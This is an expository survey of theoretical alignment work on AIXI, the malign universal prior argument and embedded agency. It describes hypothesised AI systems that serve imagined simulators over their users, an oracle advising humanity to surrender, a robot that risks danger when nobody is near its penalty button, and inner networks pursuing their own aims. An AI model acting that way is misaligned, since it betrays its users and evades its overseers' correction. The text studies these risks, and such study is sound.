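Neither speed prior runs in polynomial time on every sequence, and the proof reuses Putnam's argument. If one did, a program could use it to generate, in polynomial time, a sequence that the prior fails to predict. But the prior is guaranteed to learn sequences that can be generated in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues observe that M and the speed priors each succeed on a certain class of sequences and so cannot belong to that class themselves. Vovk's predictor takes little compute because its user fixes the limits in advance,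 but it has no guarantee for sources that exceed them.

Putnam's argument applies to bounded predictors of every size, because anyone with a copy of a predictor and enough computing power to run it can produce a sequence that the predictor will never learn. Extra computing power therefore gives a predictor no guarantee against opponents with similar resources.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

The best-known attempt to build something practical from AIXI is a program that learned Pac-Man and other simple games. Joel Veness and colleagues described it in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) and *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010). The program samples possible futures at random (the "Monte Carlo" part) instead of searching through all courses of action, and it uses a family of small decision trees in place of the list of all programs.

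Each tree predicts the next bit from at most the last D bits. For example, a tree might use only the last bit when it is a 1, but also the bit before it when it is a 0. Larger trees have less weight, in keeping with the preference for simplicity.

There are 458,330 such trees for a depth of 5, and far more for greater depths, but the program doesn't have to list them. At each point it averages two predictions with equal weight, one that ignores all earlier bits and one that also uses the next bit back. Repeating this from the deepest level up gives the same result as averaging over all the trees. With a depth of 5, each new bit requires updating only six points. Memory use is modest because the program adds branches only as data arrive.

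This is the log-loss guarantee for a restricted list, with a mixture that an ordinary computer can calculate. The mixture predicts almost as well as the best tree of the chosen depth, but it is not guaranteed to learn anything that the trees cannot express. Consider a sequence that repeats nine zeros and a one. With a depth of 5, the program uses only the last five symbols. These are all zeros at five different points in the cycle, and a one follows at only one of them. At each of these points, the program will keep giving the one a probability of about 0.2, however many cycles it has processed. A depth of 9 would solve this problem, but a longer cycle of the same kind would cause it again.

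## The argument that the universal prior contains manipulative agents

The universal prior M includes every program, however long it takes to run. Some of these programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of those. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a blog post that such beings could work out that people elsewhere rely on M and then steer those people's decisions. Researchers call a prior malign if, for some predictions, much of the weight belongs to hypotheses containing agents who shape those predictions for their own ends.

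A related idea was already circulating. In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016), Yudkowsky credits Christiano with noticing it and Rolf Nelson with an earlier, less general suggestion. In this version, a distant superintelligence runs many copies of an AI, so the AI concludes that it is probably one of them. The AI's own reasoning about the superintelligence causes the damage, so the superintelligence would do even better if the AI expected the copies but nobody ever made them.

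### The steps of the argument

Christiano's argument, which Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, fills out with examples, has six steps.

1. M weights programs by length alone. A universe with simple laws takes few bits to describe, so a program that simulates one can have a lot of weight even if it needs an astronomical number of steps.
2. Intelligent agents evolve in some of these universes and eventually control much of what happens there.
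3. Some of the agents discover that their own laws of physics are simple. They infer that events in their universe contribute to M, and that people in other universes may use M to make important decisions.
4. A program that simulates a universe also needs a rule for turning events there into output, such as reading one particular spot at fixed intervals. The agents work out which rules are short and take control of the spots that those rules read.
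5. There they write the data that some user of M has seen so far, followed by whatever they want that user to expect next.
6. This program has predicted all of the user's data correctly, so it keeps its weight as the user updates. If its share of the total is large, M's next forecast is the one that the agents chose.

To explain the fourth step, Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could control its output by moving iron. This output rule is too long to have much weight in the prior, so agents who wanted influence would look for shorter ones.

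The agents would also have to choose whom to influence. According to *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, they might sample civilisations at random and identify the data to which each applies Solomonoff induction. They would then favour cases where the user's version of M gives the agents' universe a lot of weight and where changing the forecast would benefit them most. One tempting target is the question of which program to write and run next, since an answer chosen by the agents could bring them into the user's world.

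### Why the shortest program may take a detour

Xu uses an invented programming language, python^10, to make it seem less odd that the shortest way to predict events in our universe could be a program that simulates someone else's. The language works like Python, except that one has to type every letter and digit outside quotation marks ten times. A program that prints "Hello, world!" then takes 67 characters. But Python has a command, exec, that runs any text in quotation marks as a program. Typing exec takes 40 characters in python^10, and the text inside the quotation marks can be ordinary Python, which brings the total to 66.

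Using exec saves one character here, but it would shrink a program with 1,000 letters from over 10,000 characters to little more than 1,000. Nearly every short program in python^10 would therefore use exec. If the designers had added a safety feature that ordinary Python lacks, nearly every short program would also bypass it.

Xu then considers four programs that predict what a certain person will type. The first simulates the person and their surroundings, the second simulates the whole Earth, the third simulates our whole universe, and the fourth simulates a different universe in which somebody simulates ours. Simulating our universe may take less code than simulating the Earth, because the universe probably had a simpler beginning. By the same logic, the fourth program might be even shorter if the other universe is simple enough and its inhabitants make the person easy to find.

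### Counting the bits

Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. In contests to write the shortest code, programmers have fitted the rule into 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 bytes for a rule that reads one cell at long intervals. The total is about 16 bytes, and he gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range for a universe with agents. The allowance for the starting pattern is the least certain. Small patterns can grow for ever, and one with 12 cells copies itself in a variant of the game, but neither behaviour is close to evolving a civilisation.

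The agents can offset the length of their program by selecting which users to target. Suppose that their program takes V bits, and that the honest hypothesis takes U bits for our laws of physics and P bits for a pointer to the user's sensor. If the agents spread their efforts over all possible users just as M does, they would give our user's data a share of about 2^(−(U+P)). Their hypothesis would then take V + U + P bits, V bits more than the honest one. But they can ignore users they don't care about. If they target only one in a million, each user they target gets a million times as much weight, which saves about 20 bits. The agents' hypothesis gets more weight than the honest one if selection saves more than V bits.

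Xu guesses that between one in a billion and one in a million universes use a universal machine that suits the agents, and that one decision in a thousand is important.

| What the agents ignore | Share that remains | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| Users whose machine gives the agents' universe little weight | 1 in a million to 1 in a billion | 20 to 30 |
| Unimportant decisions | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
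| Both | 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion | 30 to 40 |

Describing a universe takes 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits, so these savings are too small to offset even the shortest description. Xu also argues that the data showing that someone is making an important decision with a particular version of M must run to at least a megabyte. Any surviving program would then be at least that long, and the agents' universe would be a tiny part of it. But this counts raw data, and a short program can print a lot of raw data. The honest hypothesis has to specify a pointer to the data rather than the data itself. Picking out one atom among the 10⁸⁰ in the observable universe takes about 266 bits, plus some more for the time.

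If the agents could skip every place that isn't a decision maker's sensor, they might save most of those bits. That would offset the 128 bits needed to specify a 16-byte universe, but not the bits needed for one of 1,000 bytes. The outcome depends on quantities that nobody knows to within a factor of ten. Xu stresses that the argument requires only one suitable universe to exist, which helps his case. But a commenter on his post complains that defenders and critics alike argue in words about a counting problem, and would like to see attempts to count how many short programs contain manipulators and how many contain people to manipulate.

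### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth used to reject the argument because he thought that M's probabilities were correct, so that if M gives serious weight to simulators, we should too, and nobody is being tricked. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he explains that conversations at a conference persuaded him otherwise. M gives no special weight to the possibility that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. It treats a robot's camera as no more likely a source of its data than the middle of a star or a random dust cloud. Agents who care only about decision makers would not simulate the view from a dust cloud, so the hypothesis that they are simulating the data needs almost no extra information to pick out the camera.

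Wyeth compares this to telling someone that they would probably be a rock, not a thinking being, unless a thinking creator wanted them to exist, and that they had better find out what the creator wants. He had expected Occam's razor to keep M from giving much weight to this kind of reasoning, but he now thinks M would give it more weight than we might.

He also argues that the agents' advantage should be small. If a short program produces a universe full of intelligent life, then that program is a short description of what intelligent life is. An honest hypothesis can use the same description to specify that the data come from an intelligent being's sensor, so it can't be much longer than the agents' hypothesis, whatever the exact numbers are. This argument seems strong, and it conflicts with other claims in the debate that manipulative hypotheses are astronomically more likely.

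Wyeth adds that the agents' universe has to be simple, yet life has to evolve in it without the program specifying it, because a program that already described intelligence could point straight to the user. Evolution also has to happen fairly quickly, since a very late moment may take many bits to specify. The agents need a great deal of computing power and a strong desire to influence universes they can never visit, a desire Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. He guesses that M "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and he isn't sure whether the question matters for AI alignment.

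### Channels, costs and rival agents

A very short output rule would probably start reading at the beginning of time, long before any agents exist to control what it reads. Xu reports Christiano's reply that the honest hypothesis has the same handicap, because a program that predicts what someone will type next also has to start reading at a particular late moment and in a particular place. The agents' rule only has to be short compared with rules that predict equally well, and some very large numbers have short descriptions. If a rule reads a cell too often for any machine to change it in time, the agents can choose a slower rule.

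M doesn't penalise long running times, but the agents would still need computing power to simulate other universes in enough detail to know what the users there have seen. They could be using that power for something they value more. Xu answers that they could spread the effort over many universes, and that some civilisations may have computing power to spare. He concedes that they would need far more of it if a user's data depended on precise details of history. One possible defence is therefore to let such details determine the choice of universal machine. Agents who couldn't predict the machine would lose the 20 to 30 bits they gain from specialising in it. The defence fails against agents who can easily run exact simulations.

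The influence of agents with opposite aims might also cancel out. If a hundred civilisations push a forecast in a hundred directions, their average effect could be close to zero, and they might foresee this and not try. Xu answers that the simplest civilisation may outweigh all the others, since every extra bit halves a program's weight. Xu also suggests that a hundred civilisations of equal weight could each act with a probability of 1 per cent, so that usually only a few push at once. The first answer is better, because the second requires civilisations that can't communicate to keep to an agreement, and Wyeth points out that inhabitants of computable universes may find it hard to reason about each other.

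The argument may also be self-defeating. If everyone who understands M refuses to rely on it, the manipulative agents have no decisions to influence and no reason to try. But this doesn't protect anyone in a universe where people start using M before they have thought of the problem.

### Whether more data would expose the manipulators

A program loses weight when its predictions fail. In his review of Xu's post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued mainly that this leaves the agents no freedom to manipulate predictions. With enough data, Solomonoff induction predicts as well as the best program in any computable world, so agents who use their influence to mislead will lose it.

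Christiano's agents decide for themselves when to mislead, and that decision adds nothing to the program's length. The objection therefore doesn't require the program to contain an explicit instruction to turn dishonest at some point. Such an instruction would make the program longer and so less likely.

Suppose that the agents' hypothesis outweighs the honest one by 1,000 to 1. The ratio stays the same while both predict correctly. If the agents then give a probability of 10 per cent to something that happens, and the honest hypothesis gives it nearly 100 per cent, the ratio drops to about 100 to 1. After three such lies, the two hypotheses have about equal weight. If the agents give the actual outcome a probability of zero, a single lie eliminates them. The log-loss bound therefore limits how often the agents can mislead, but they can be honest for as long as they like and save their lies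 for the decisions they care about.

A commenter replied to Wentworth that the agents can do harm if they can recognise important decisions on which the user gets no feedback, or gets it too late to recover. Wentworth liked this framing, and held that the user would need training data covering every kind of decision the agents could recognise, with correct answers for each. The commenter nevertheless thought the problem was unlikely to matter much in realistic cases.

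Wentworth also noted that the guarantee fails if the predictor's output affects its later input, as AIXI's does, because the world is then no longer computable. He concluded that M is malign only in settings where researchers already know that Solomonoff induction fails. He expects a better theory of agents that are part of their world to remove the problem.

Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, doubts that data would help even before the agents have lied. In his example, the agents live under the same laws of physics as the user and run a trillion simulations of the user's planet. They could stop each simulation soon after interfering with it and start a new one from an untouched copy that matches the latest real events. However long the user went without seeing any interference, the number of simulations in which it was about to happen would stay the same.

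Wyeth answers that the agents' hypothesis must also specify when they interfere. Only a few moments have short descriptions, so such moments become rarer over time, and the user should eventually learn that nobody will interfere. He admits that this could take many years, and that the fear of interference might return around important decisions. He also denies that running a trillion simulations multiplies the weight by a trillion, because specifying which simulation the user is in can take up to 40 bits, which would cancel the gain.

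### Can agents in a program predict someone who uses M?

Most versions of the argument have the agents "searching" for universes where someone uses M. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument*, nostalgebraist (2024) doubts that this makes sense, because the agents live inside a program and no program can compute M. They therefore can't simulate anyone who uses M, but at best people who use some computable substitute.

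A substitute for M would be hard for the agents to influence. It has to give up on slow programs at some point, and people who want an answer soon would choose one that favours fast programs. A universe that must evolve a civilisation before it prints anything useful is extremely slow, so the substitute would give it little or no weight. If the substitute did run the agents' universe, agents who simulated its users would also have to simulate themselves, along with all the irrelevant stars and programs. Their simulation would reach the moment when users read the output long after that moment had passed in the agents' own history. On this view, the agents can influence M but can't reason about it well enough to benefit, and they have no way to influence the fast substitutes they can reason about.

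Some readers thought that this demanded too much of the agents. One imagined being among ten experts who advise a government. An expert could guess how the government decides whom to trust, and exploit that, without building a second government and hiring copies of the other nine. nostalgebraist had allowed for this possibility. In his view, the argument works only if understanding a predictor well enough to control it takes less power than running it, and he hadn't seen anyone show that this is true here.

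The objection is weaker than it looks for someone who uses M itself. The user's history may be computable until the first time anyone consults M, and a patient agent could simulate it up to that point. The agent could then write down the user's data and add the continuation it wants, without calculating M's answer. The objection is much stronger for substitutes for M. Another reader pointed out that if we approximated M on our own computers, programs like the agents' universe would contribute exactly zero, because we could never run them for long enough. Only users with vastly more computing power than ours would be exposed to manipulation. If manipulation requires the predictor to run the manipulators' universe in full, it is an artefact of assuming unlimited computation.

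### Kosoy's case that unlimited computation is not the cause

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, thinks that the focus on Solomonoff induction hides how general the danger is. In her review of Xu's post, she names three conditions that she considers sufficient for the danger to arise.

- The AI prefers simple explanations.
- Its hypotheses are about its own observations and actions, and not just about the world.
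- It can reason well enough to estimate which civilisations exist across possible universes and what they want. Kosoy calls this study metacosmology.

She illustrates them with a story in which wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence to save their world from monsters. The being soon understands that world's laws, but it can't explain why it is itself and not a wizard or a milkmaid. Then it realises that many simple universes would contain civilisations with a reason to simulate its exact point of view. It concludes that simulators are its real summoners and sets out to serve them.

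The being estimates what simulators are like in general without running another universe, much as an economist can draw conclusions about a market without simulating every customer. This gives Kosoy an answer to nostalgebraist's objection about slow programs, because a fast predictor might be unable to simulate the agents' universe and still reach the same belief by reasoning.

Her second condition matters because of what she calls bridge rules. A hypothesis about an AI's observations has to describe a world and also include a bridge rule, which specifies which events in that world the AI sees. In the non-manipulative hypothesis, the rule has to pick out a particular camera on a particular planet. Simulators can make their rule much shorter by putting the AI's point of view somewhere easy to find. To get rid of bridge rules, Kosoy proposes infra-Bayesian physicalism, which builds on infra-Bayesianism,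 a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses don't include the exact truth. In the physicalist version, hypotheses describe the world itself and not one agent's view of it. She says manipulative hypotheses would still exist but would lose their astronomical advantage.

Removing that advantage would make other safeguards possible. For example, an AI might act only if the action is acceptable under every reasonably likely hypothesis. But if manipulative hypotheses held all but a billionth of the weight, the AI would ignore the honest one. The honest hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of its rivals for such a safeguard to work. A commenter doubted that removing bridge rules would bring it that close. Kosoy asked what a manipulative hypothesis could still explain about the laws of physics that the honest one couldn't. She suspects that under her theory an AI and its user would come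 to hold the same beliefs, but she has no proof.

Another commenter thought that a person would never reason as the being does. He said no argument about distant simulators would persuade him to stab his family, because his attachment to the people in front of him is stronger than his confidence in any such argument. He suggested building AI that stops and asks when its motives conflict. Kosoy replied that people already do drastic things for reasons they believe in, such as cutting someone open for surgery, and that an AI which stopped at every slight conflict would never act. He also found it hard to imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in any argument from metacosmology. Kosoy attributed this to not knowing the subject, and asked him to imagine that it explained the exact values of certain physical constants when nothing else could. He then asked whether she would believe the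 simulators' story if she studied metacosmology herself. She answered that it depends on one's point of view, because the story seems convincing to the summoned being but less so to a milkmaid, whom simulators would have little reason to target.

The third condition is the least supported. A preference for simple explanations is common, and many AI designs predict their own observations. But nobody has shown that any amount of reasoning would reveal what the inhabitants of other universes want. A commenter on Wyeth's post argues that reasoning can't reveal this, because the idea that we live in a simulation fits every possible observation and so predicts nothing in particular.

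### An oracle that believes it is in a simulation

David Matolcsi (2024) makes the argument without the universal prior in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*. In his story, humanity has built an oracle, an AI that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Aliens demand territory, and humanity asks the oracle whether humanity's president will approve of the outcome in ten years if humanity goes to war, and if it gives in. By any normal calculation, humans would win the war and the president would be satisfied.

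But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle in such a crisis takes few resources. There might be a million simulated crises for every real one, and their creators want oracles to recommend whatever suits them. The oracle guesses that values like the aliens' are more common among these creators than human values. It therefore expects that a simulated president would approve of advice to give in but not of advice to go to war. Since it believes it is probably in a simulation, it tells humanity to give in.

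Matolcsi blames two features of the set-up. The first is that the oracle and the humans have different evidence about whether they are in a simulation. A farmer who loses his land to the aliens can object that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to fool an oracle, but the oracle can reply that he may not exist beyond the one sentence it has heard from him. The second, more serious one is the mistake of asking for probabilities without considering how much each case matters.

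Weighting decisions by what is at stake can reverse which option scores higher. Suppose there is one real crisis and a million simulated ones. In the real crisis, there is a 90 per cent chance that the president would approve of war and a 20 per cent chance that he would approve of giving in. In the simulations, he always approves of giving in and never of war. The oracle then puts the chance of approval at about one in a million for war and almost 100 per cent for giving in. But if the real decision is given ten billion times the weight of each simulated one, war scores 9 billion and giving in scores about 2 billion, of which the simulations contribute only about a million.

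Matolcsi thinks the universal prior enters the argument only as a way to weigh cases against each other in an infinite universe. It then doesn't matter whether agents in very simple universes could control a short output channel, since the simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations. Nor does it matter that M is uncomputable, because the oracle only has to make reasonable guesses. His version avoids nostalgebraist's objection, but it depends just as heavily on the oracle's ability to guess what simulators want. He replies to critics that the simulators would have at least one common interest, which is for humanity to hand power to an AI that works out the simulators' values and serves them. Still, he expects none of this to matter in the real world for some time, and he thinks there are more ordinary reasons not to base decisions on an oracle's predictions.

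### Speed priors and neural networks

A speed prior could defend against these agents by penalising programs that take a long time to run. If it divides each program's weight by its running time, a program that needs 10⁵⁰ steps loses about 166 bits, far more than the 30 to 40 bits that, by Xu's figures, the agents gain from selection. However, a non-manipulative program that simulates our whole universe from the beginning would incur a similar penalty. The defence therefore works only if some non-manipulative programs predict well without simulating everything, as most of science does.

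Xu thinks that a speed prior might help, but that a universe with very fast agents could still dominate the prior. He also reports an argument by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger that even fast programs could be malign. A quick way to solve a classification task might be to search for a neural network and then use it. Searching for a network that is also fast could take longer, so the fastest program overall may contain a network that runs for longer than it needs to. The network could use the extra time to pursue its own aims. This route to manipulation is different because the agent arises inside the predictor and doesn't need a universe to evolve in.

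According to Xu, Christiano argues that neural networks are also likely to generalise catastrophically because of their built-in preferences, which act as a kind of prior. Kosoy agrees that her three conditions could apply to neural networks. In the comments on nostalgebraist's post, one reader considers the subject irrelevant to AI developed from language models, because such a system could recognise and discount the manipulators' hypotheses, as people can. Another thinks it is relevant as an extreme case of a common problem, in which a badly chosen prior leads to unexpected behaviour. He gives the example of a game-playing program that learns to overvalue a local goal because nothing in its initial assumptions prevents this.

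None of this work includes an experiment, and the case for applying the argument to speed priors or neural networks rests entirely on reasoning. Nobody can run M to see whether its forecasts are manipulated. One could test whether a trained system changes its forecasts after reasoning about who might be simulating it. If it didn't, Kosoy could still say that the system wasn't yet capable enough to meet her third condition.

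## An agent that is not part of the world it models

Kosoy wants an AI's hypotheses to describe the world rather than one agent's view of it. AIXI's hypotheses describe only the agent's view, and none of them includes the machine that chooses its actions. Real AI systems are embedded agents, running on chips that can overheat, lose power or be hit by a falling object.

Several parts of AIXI's definition separate the agent from the world it models. Each hypothesis is a program that receives AIXI's actions as a free input, so it doesn't have to model how they are produced. The formula also maximises over actions at every later cycle, so AIXI plans as if it will always choose well and remember everything it has seen. And AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so no hypothesis could contain an exact copy of it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*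 (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them.

### The anvil problem

Critics of AIXI imagine a robot that runs a good approximation of it and eventually drops an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. Whether the robot would do so depends on which beliefs AIXI can form about damage.

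| Belief about what follows when the anvil falls | Can AIXI hold it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The picture stays black and the reward stays at 0 | Yes | A program can produce those percepts |
| The command "left" moves the right arm | Yes | A program can respond to actions in any computable way |
| Commands no longer do anything | Yes | A program can ignore its input |
| AIXI will choose badly or forget what it has seen | No | Its plans assume the best choice, given the full history |
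| The calculation will stop, because the computer under the anvil is doing it | No | Actions enter every program from outside |

AIXI can therefore predict any effect of the anvil that would show up in its percepts, but not damage to its own reasoning.

Suppose that the robot earns an average reward of 0.5 per cycle, and could earn 0.55 if it cleared a shelf by tipping an anvil onto the box that houses its computer. Under one hypothesis, the box has no effect on reward, and the robot would earn 0.55 for ever. Under the other, crushing the box stops all reward. Both fit everything the robot has seen, so their relative weight depends only on the lengths of their programs. If the program for the second is 5 bits longer, it has 1/33 of their joint weight. The robot then expects 0.533 per cycle from tipping the anvil, so it tips it. If the program is only 3 bits longer, it has 1/9 of the weight,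 the expected reward is 0.489, and the robot leaves the anvil alone.

Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI*, a mock dialogue, gives a reason to think that the program that predicts death will be the longer one. In the robot's experience, every run of bad rewards has eventually ended. A program that reproduces this complicated history and then predicts zeros forever needs a special rule that none of the robot's experience so far requires. Bensinger compares this to someone who has had several strange accidents with a toaster that morning wondering whether the universe will end if they use it again.

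This argument is convincing for a robot that knows little about its hardware. A better-informed AIXI might explain its percepts as the signal on a wire behind a particular camera. Ordinary physics then predicts that the wire will go dead once the anvil lands, and a program that predicts continuing pictures needs an extra rule. Bensinger expects that for every such realistic program, a simpler one will match its past successes and then predict something unphysical. He doesn't construct an example, and a law of physics is usually shorter without an exception for the anvil.

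Christiano once argued that AIXI would go wrong in a different way. If it controlled a robot, it would learn physics, discover that the robot's computer already explains the robot's movements, and conclude that its choices have no effect. Wyeth replies that the programs AIXI considers receive its actions as input, so a program that uses them is shorter than one that works them out from the physics of the computer.

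### Teaching the robot to be afraid

Xia, Bensinger's fictional defender of AIXI, proposes several repairs. One is to lower the robot's reward a little whenever it goes near a cliff or lifts an anvil. Bensinger objects that this teaches the robot what its programmers consider deadly, and they may overlook some dangers. The robot might also suspect that a large reward lies at the foot of the cliff and judge a small penalty worth risking. And if it notices that penalties come only when somebody's hand is near a button, it has a reason to try the cliff when nobody is there.

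Xia also suggests deleting every hypothesis in which high rewards continue after signs of imminent death. The programmers would then have to list in advance every sequence of camera images that could immediately precede the robot's destruction. Another proposal is to start the robot in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if it loses its body. Bensinger answers that this false belief would either distort the robot's other decisions or be corrected by the evidence.

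His other main point is that AIXI cannot learn from what happens to other minds in the way people do. Someone who sees a drug confuse other people infers that it would confuse them too, because they think of themselves as one mind among many. AIXI can predict what the drug does to human brains, but nothing in its hypotheses represents AIXI as a mind of the same kind. This matters for anything that changes how the agent reasons, including upgrades. It hardly matters for sensor damage, because a program that places AIXI's camera in one robot will model that camera like the cameras AIXI has observed in other robots.

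### Death as a permanent bad reward

Three anonymous specialists in AIXI commented on Bensinger's criticisms. One of them sees no real difference between the end of all observations and a fixed observation, such as "black", with a fixed reward that may be the worst possible. AIXI's hypotheses already include programs that produce this output. On this view, a change to the chip that turns one command into another is also just a different environment, provided that a program could compute the change. If no program could, no computable agent could learn it either.

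The specialist accepts that AIXI cannot fully understand its own workings, but doubts that people can understand theirs. Any learner that doesn't yet know about anvils might drop one on itself. Its designers could raise AIXI as parents raise a child, giving it very low rewards for dangerous experiments. This might even be easier than parenting, because AIXI explores only when it expects to benefit.

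The reply is right about what AIXI can represent. The universal prior even includes programs that print the data so far and then stop, and one can read the missing probability as the chance of death. But on this reading, subtracting a constant from every reward can change what the agent chooses, when normally it makes no difference. If death counts as zero reward and rewards run from 0 to 1, death is as bad as the worst possible life. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, death becomes as good as the best possible life, and an agent that used to earn 0.5 per cycle now earns −0.5 and prefers death.

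Survival also biases what the agent learns. If one hypothesis gives AIXI a 1 per cent chance of dying in each cycle and another gives it no chance of dying, each cycle that AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by 0.99. After 100 cycles the odds fall to 37 per cent of their initial value, and after 1,000 cycles to about 0.004 per cent. This happens however great the danger really was, because AIXI never observes its own death. It may still expect to die from actions that it has never tried.

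### Learning from actions that the agent did not choose

Wyeth wants AIXI to learn about its hardware from harmless tampering. Suppose engineers hold a magnet to one of the robot's fuses. AIXI chooses "left", the disturbed circuit sends "right", and the robot sees its arm move right.

The obvious way to extend AIXI to such a history is to record "right" as its action. The percept then matches the action, so there is nothing to explain. Wyeth compares this to a friend who plays the video game badly for a while and then hands over the controller. The friend's moves show how the game responds, but not why the friend made them.

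In Wyeth's version, AIXI ignores the recorded actions. It recomputes the action it would have chosen at each earlier step, given its percepts, and treats that as the action it took. The recomputed action is "left" while the camera shows the arm moving right, so a program that models the environment has to account for the mismatch. Programs in which magnets near the fuses disturb the robot's commands therefore gain weight. If these disturbances follow the laws of physics, the same laws imply that an anvil would disturb the commands permanently. The robot can then avoid anvils without believing that its choices come from the computer.

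Wyeth proves that if the tampering changes actions in a computable way, the modified agent earns exactly as much as ordinary AIXI would in an environment with the tampering built in. The proof doesn't cover approximations. An approximation that gets more computing power will find that some of its past choices were not the best, and may mistake them for hardware faults. It might then seek still more computing power to prevent more of these faults, though Wyeth has not been able to prove that it would. In the forum encyclopedia entry *Anvil Problem*, Fox reports the suggestion that such a redefinition may solve the problem in practice, but says researchers still need a correct account of self-modification.

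### Bargaining with a mind reader

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises a different objection to AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI. Suppose the agent must negotiate with someone who can read its code and will only make a deal if the agent runs a certain program internally as a binding commitment. Every AIXI-type hypothesis gives the same probabilities for two agents that take the same actions, whatever they calculate internally. The agent therefore can't treat a possible observer as a reason to run a program. A permanent bad reward doesn't help here, because the agent is missing a belief about the calculation itself.

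Wyeth replies that people would do no better. If a doctor would treat a patient only after a brain scan showed a particular result, the patient could at most try to produce it by steering their attention. He suggests giving a practical version of AIXI a mental workspace, so that it chooses some of its internal calculations and observes their results, as it does with outward actions. He also thinks that such situations almost never arise. That is true for people, but an AI system would face them far more often, because developers can inspect its code and internal activity whenever they like.

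### Two AIXIs in one world

AIXI also has trouble with other agents like itself. A Bayesian learner satisfies the grain-of-truth condition if it gives positive weight to the process that generates its data. This is realisability applied to a world with other learners in it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1993 result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer that explains the condition's importance in game theory. If all players in a repeated game meet the condition, their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

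The condition is hard to meet. Suppose each of two players lists the strategies the other might use, weights them, and works out the best reply to the mixture. Player A's best reply may not be on player B's list. If B adds it, B's beliefs change, and so may B's own best reply. A must then add that reply, which can change A's behaviour again. The players need a list that already contains the best replies to weighted mixtures of its own strategies.

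AIXI's hypotheses include only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and no program can approximate AIXI's behaviour in this way. If two AIXI agents share a world, neither agent's hypotheses therefore include that world, and each loses the guarantee that its predictions will converge to the truth. The log-loss bound still holds, so each will predict the other about as well as any program could, though even the best program may predict poorly.

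Bounded agents have the same difficulty. Like the predictor with a fixed time limit, AIXItl takes too long to run to be one of the programs it considers.

### Oracles that answer questions about their users

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. The classic example reports whether a given program will ever halt. It can't do this for machines that consult the oracle, so determining whether those halt requires a stronger oracle, and so on without end.

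Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute avoided this regress in 2015 with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers whether a given machine, which may consult the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Meulemans and colleagues illustrate why the randomness matters with a machine built to contradict the oracle. The machine queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting a 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong, because the machine would always output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. But if the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the machine outputs a 1 with a probability of exactly one half, the one case where a random answer is allowed.

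Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are machines with access to a reflective oracle. Such a machine can simulate reflective AIXI, so a world that contains several reflective AIXIs is among each agent's hypotheses, and the grain-of-truth condition holds.

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and others showed in 2016 that at least one is limit-computable, meaning a program's estimates eventually settle on it. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is better than anyone has proved for exact AIXI.

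The oracle has other drawbacks. When a machine never produces an output, a reflective oracle may assign the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily, whereas in Solomonoff induction such machines contribute nothing. Wyeth adds that no single reflective oracle is the natural choice, so the oracle must be chosen arbitrarily, as the universal machine is. Reflective AIXI still needs unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter consider it an open question how it would treat its own improvement.

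### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective AIXI has other agents among its hypotheses but still treats its own actions as a free input. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues describe an agent called Self-AIXI that learns to predict its own actions. For each available action, Self-AIXI estimates the total reward it would get if it then behaved as its self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate. This improves slightly on the predicted behaviour, the self-model learns to predict the improved behaviour, and the next choice improves on that. MuZero, a program that learned chess and Go, works in a similar way.

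Self-prediction solves one part of the anvil problem. Self-AIXI predicts its later actions instead of assuming they will be the best ones, so it can in principle expect to act badly after an injury.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI under certain assumptions, and conjectured that one of those assumptions holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture with a dogmatic prior. For some universal machines, an agent that plans any fixed number of steps ahead never reaches the policy that is best according to its own beliefs. Wyeth's *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025) had independently indicated, without a rigorous proof, that Self-AIXI can fail to converge to AIXI.

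Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. The most direct way to join them is to treat actions and percepts as a single sequence and predict the whole sequence with the universal prior. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. People had long assumed that it would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can.

The failure occurs in almost the simplest possible environment, in which each percept repeats the action before it. For some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct percepts shrinks towards zero as the sequence goes on. AIXI itself doesn't have this problem, because its hypotheses include the copying rule and don't have to predict the actions.

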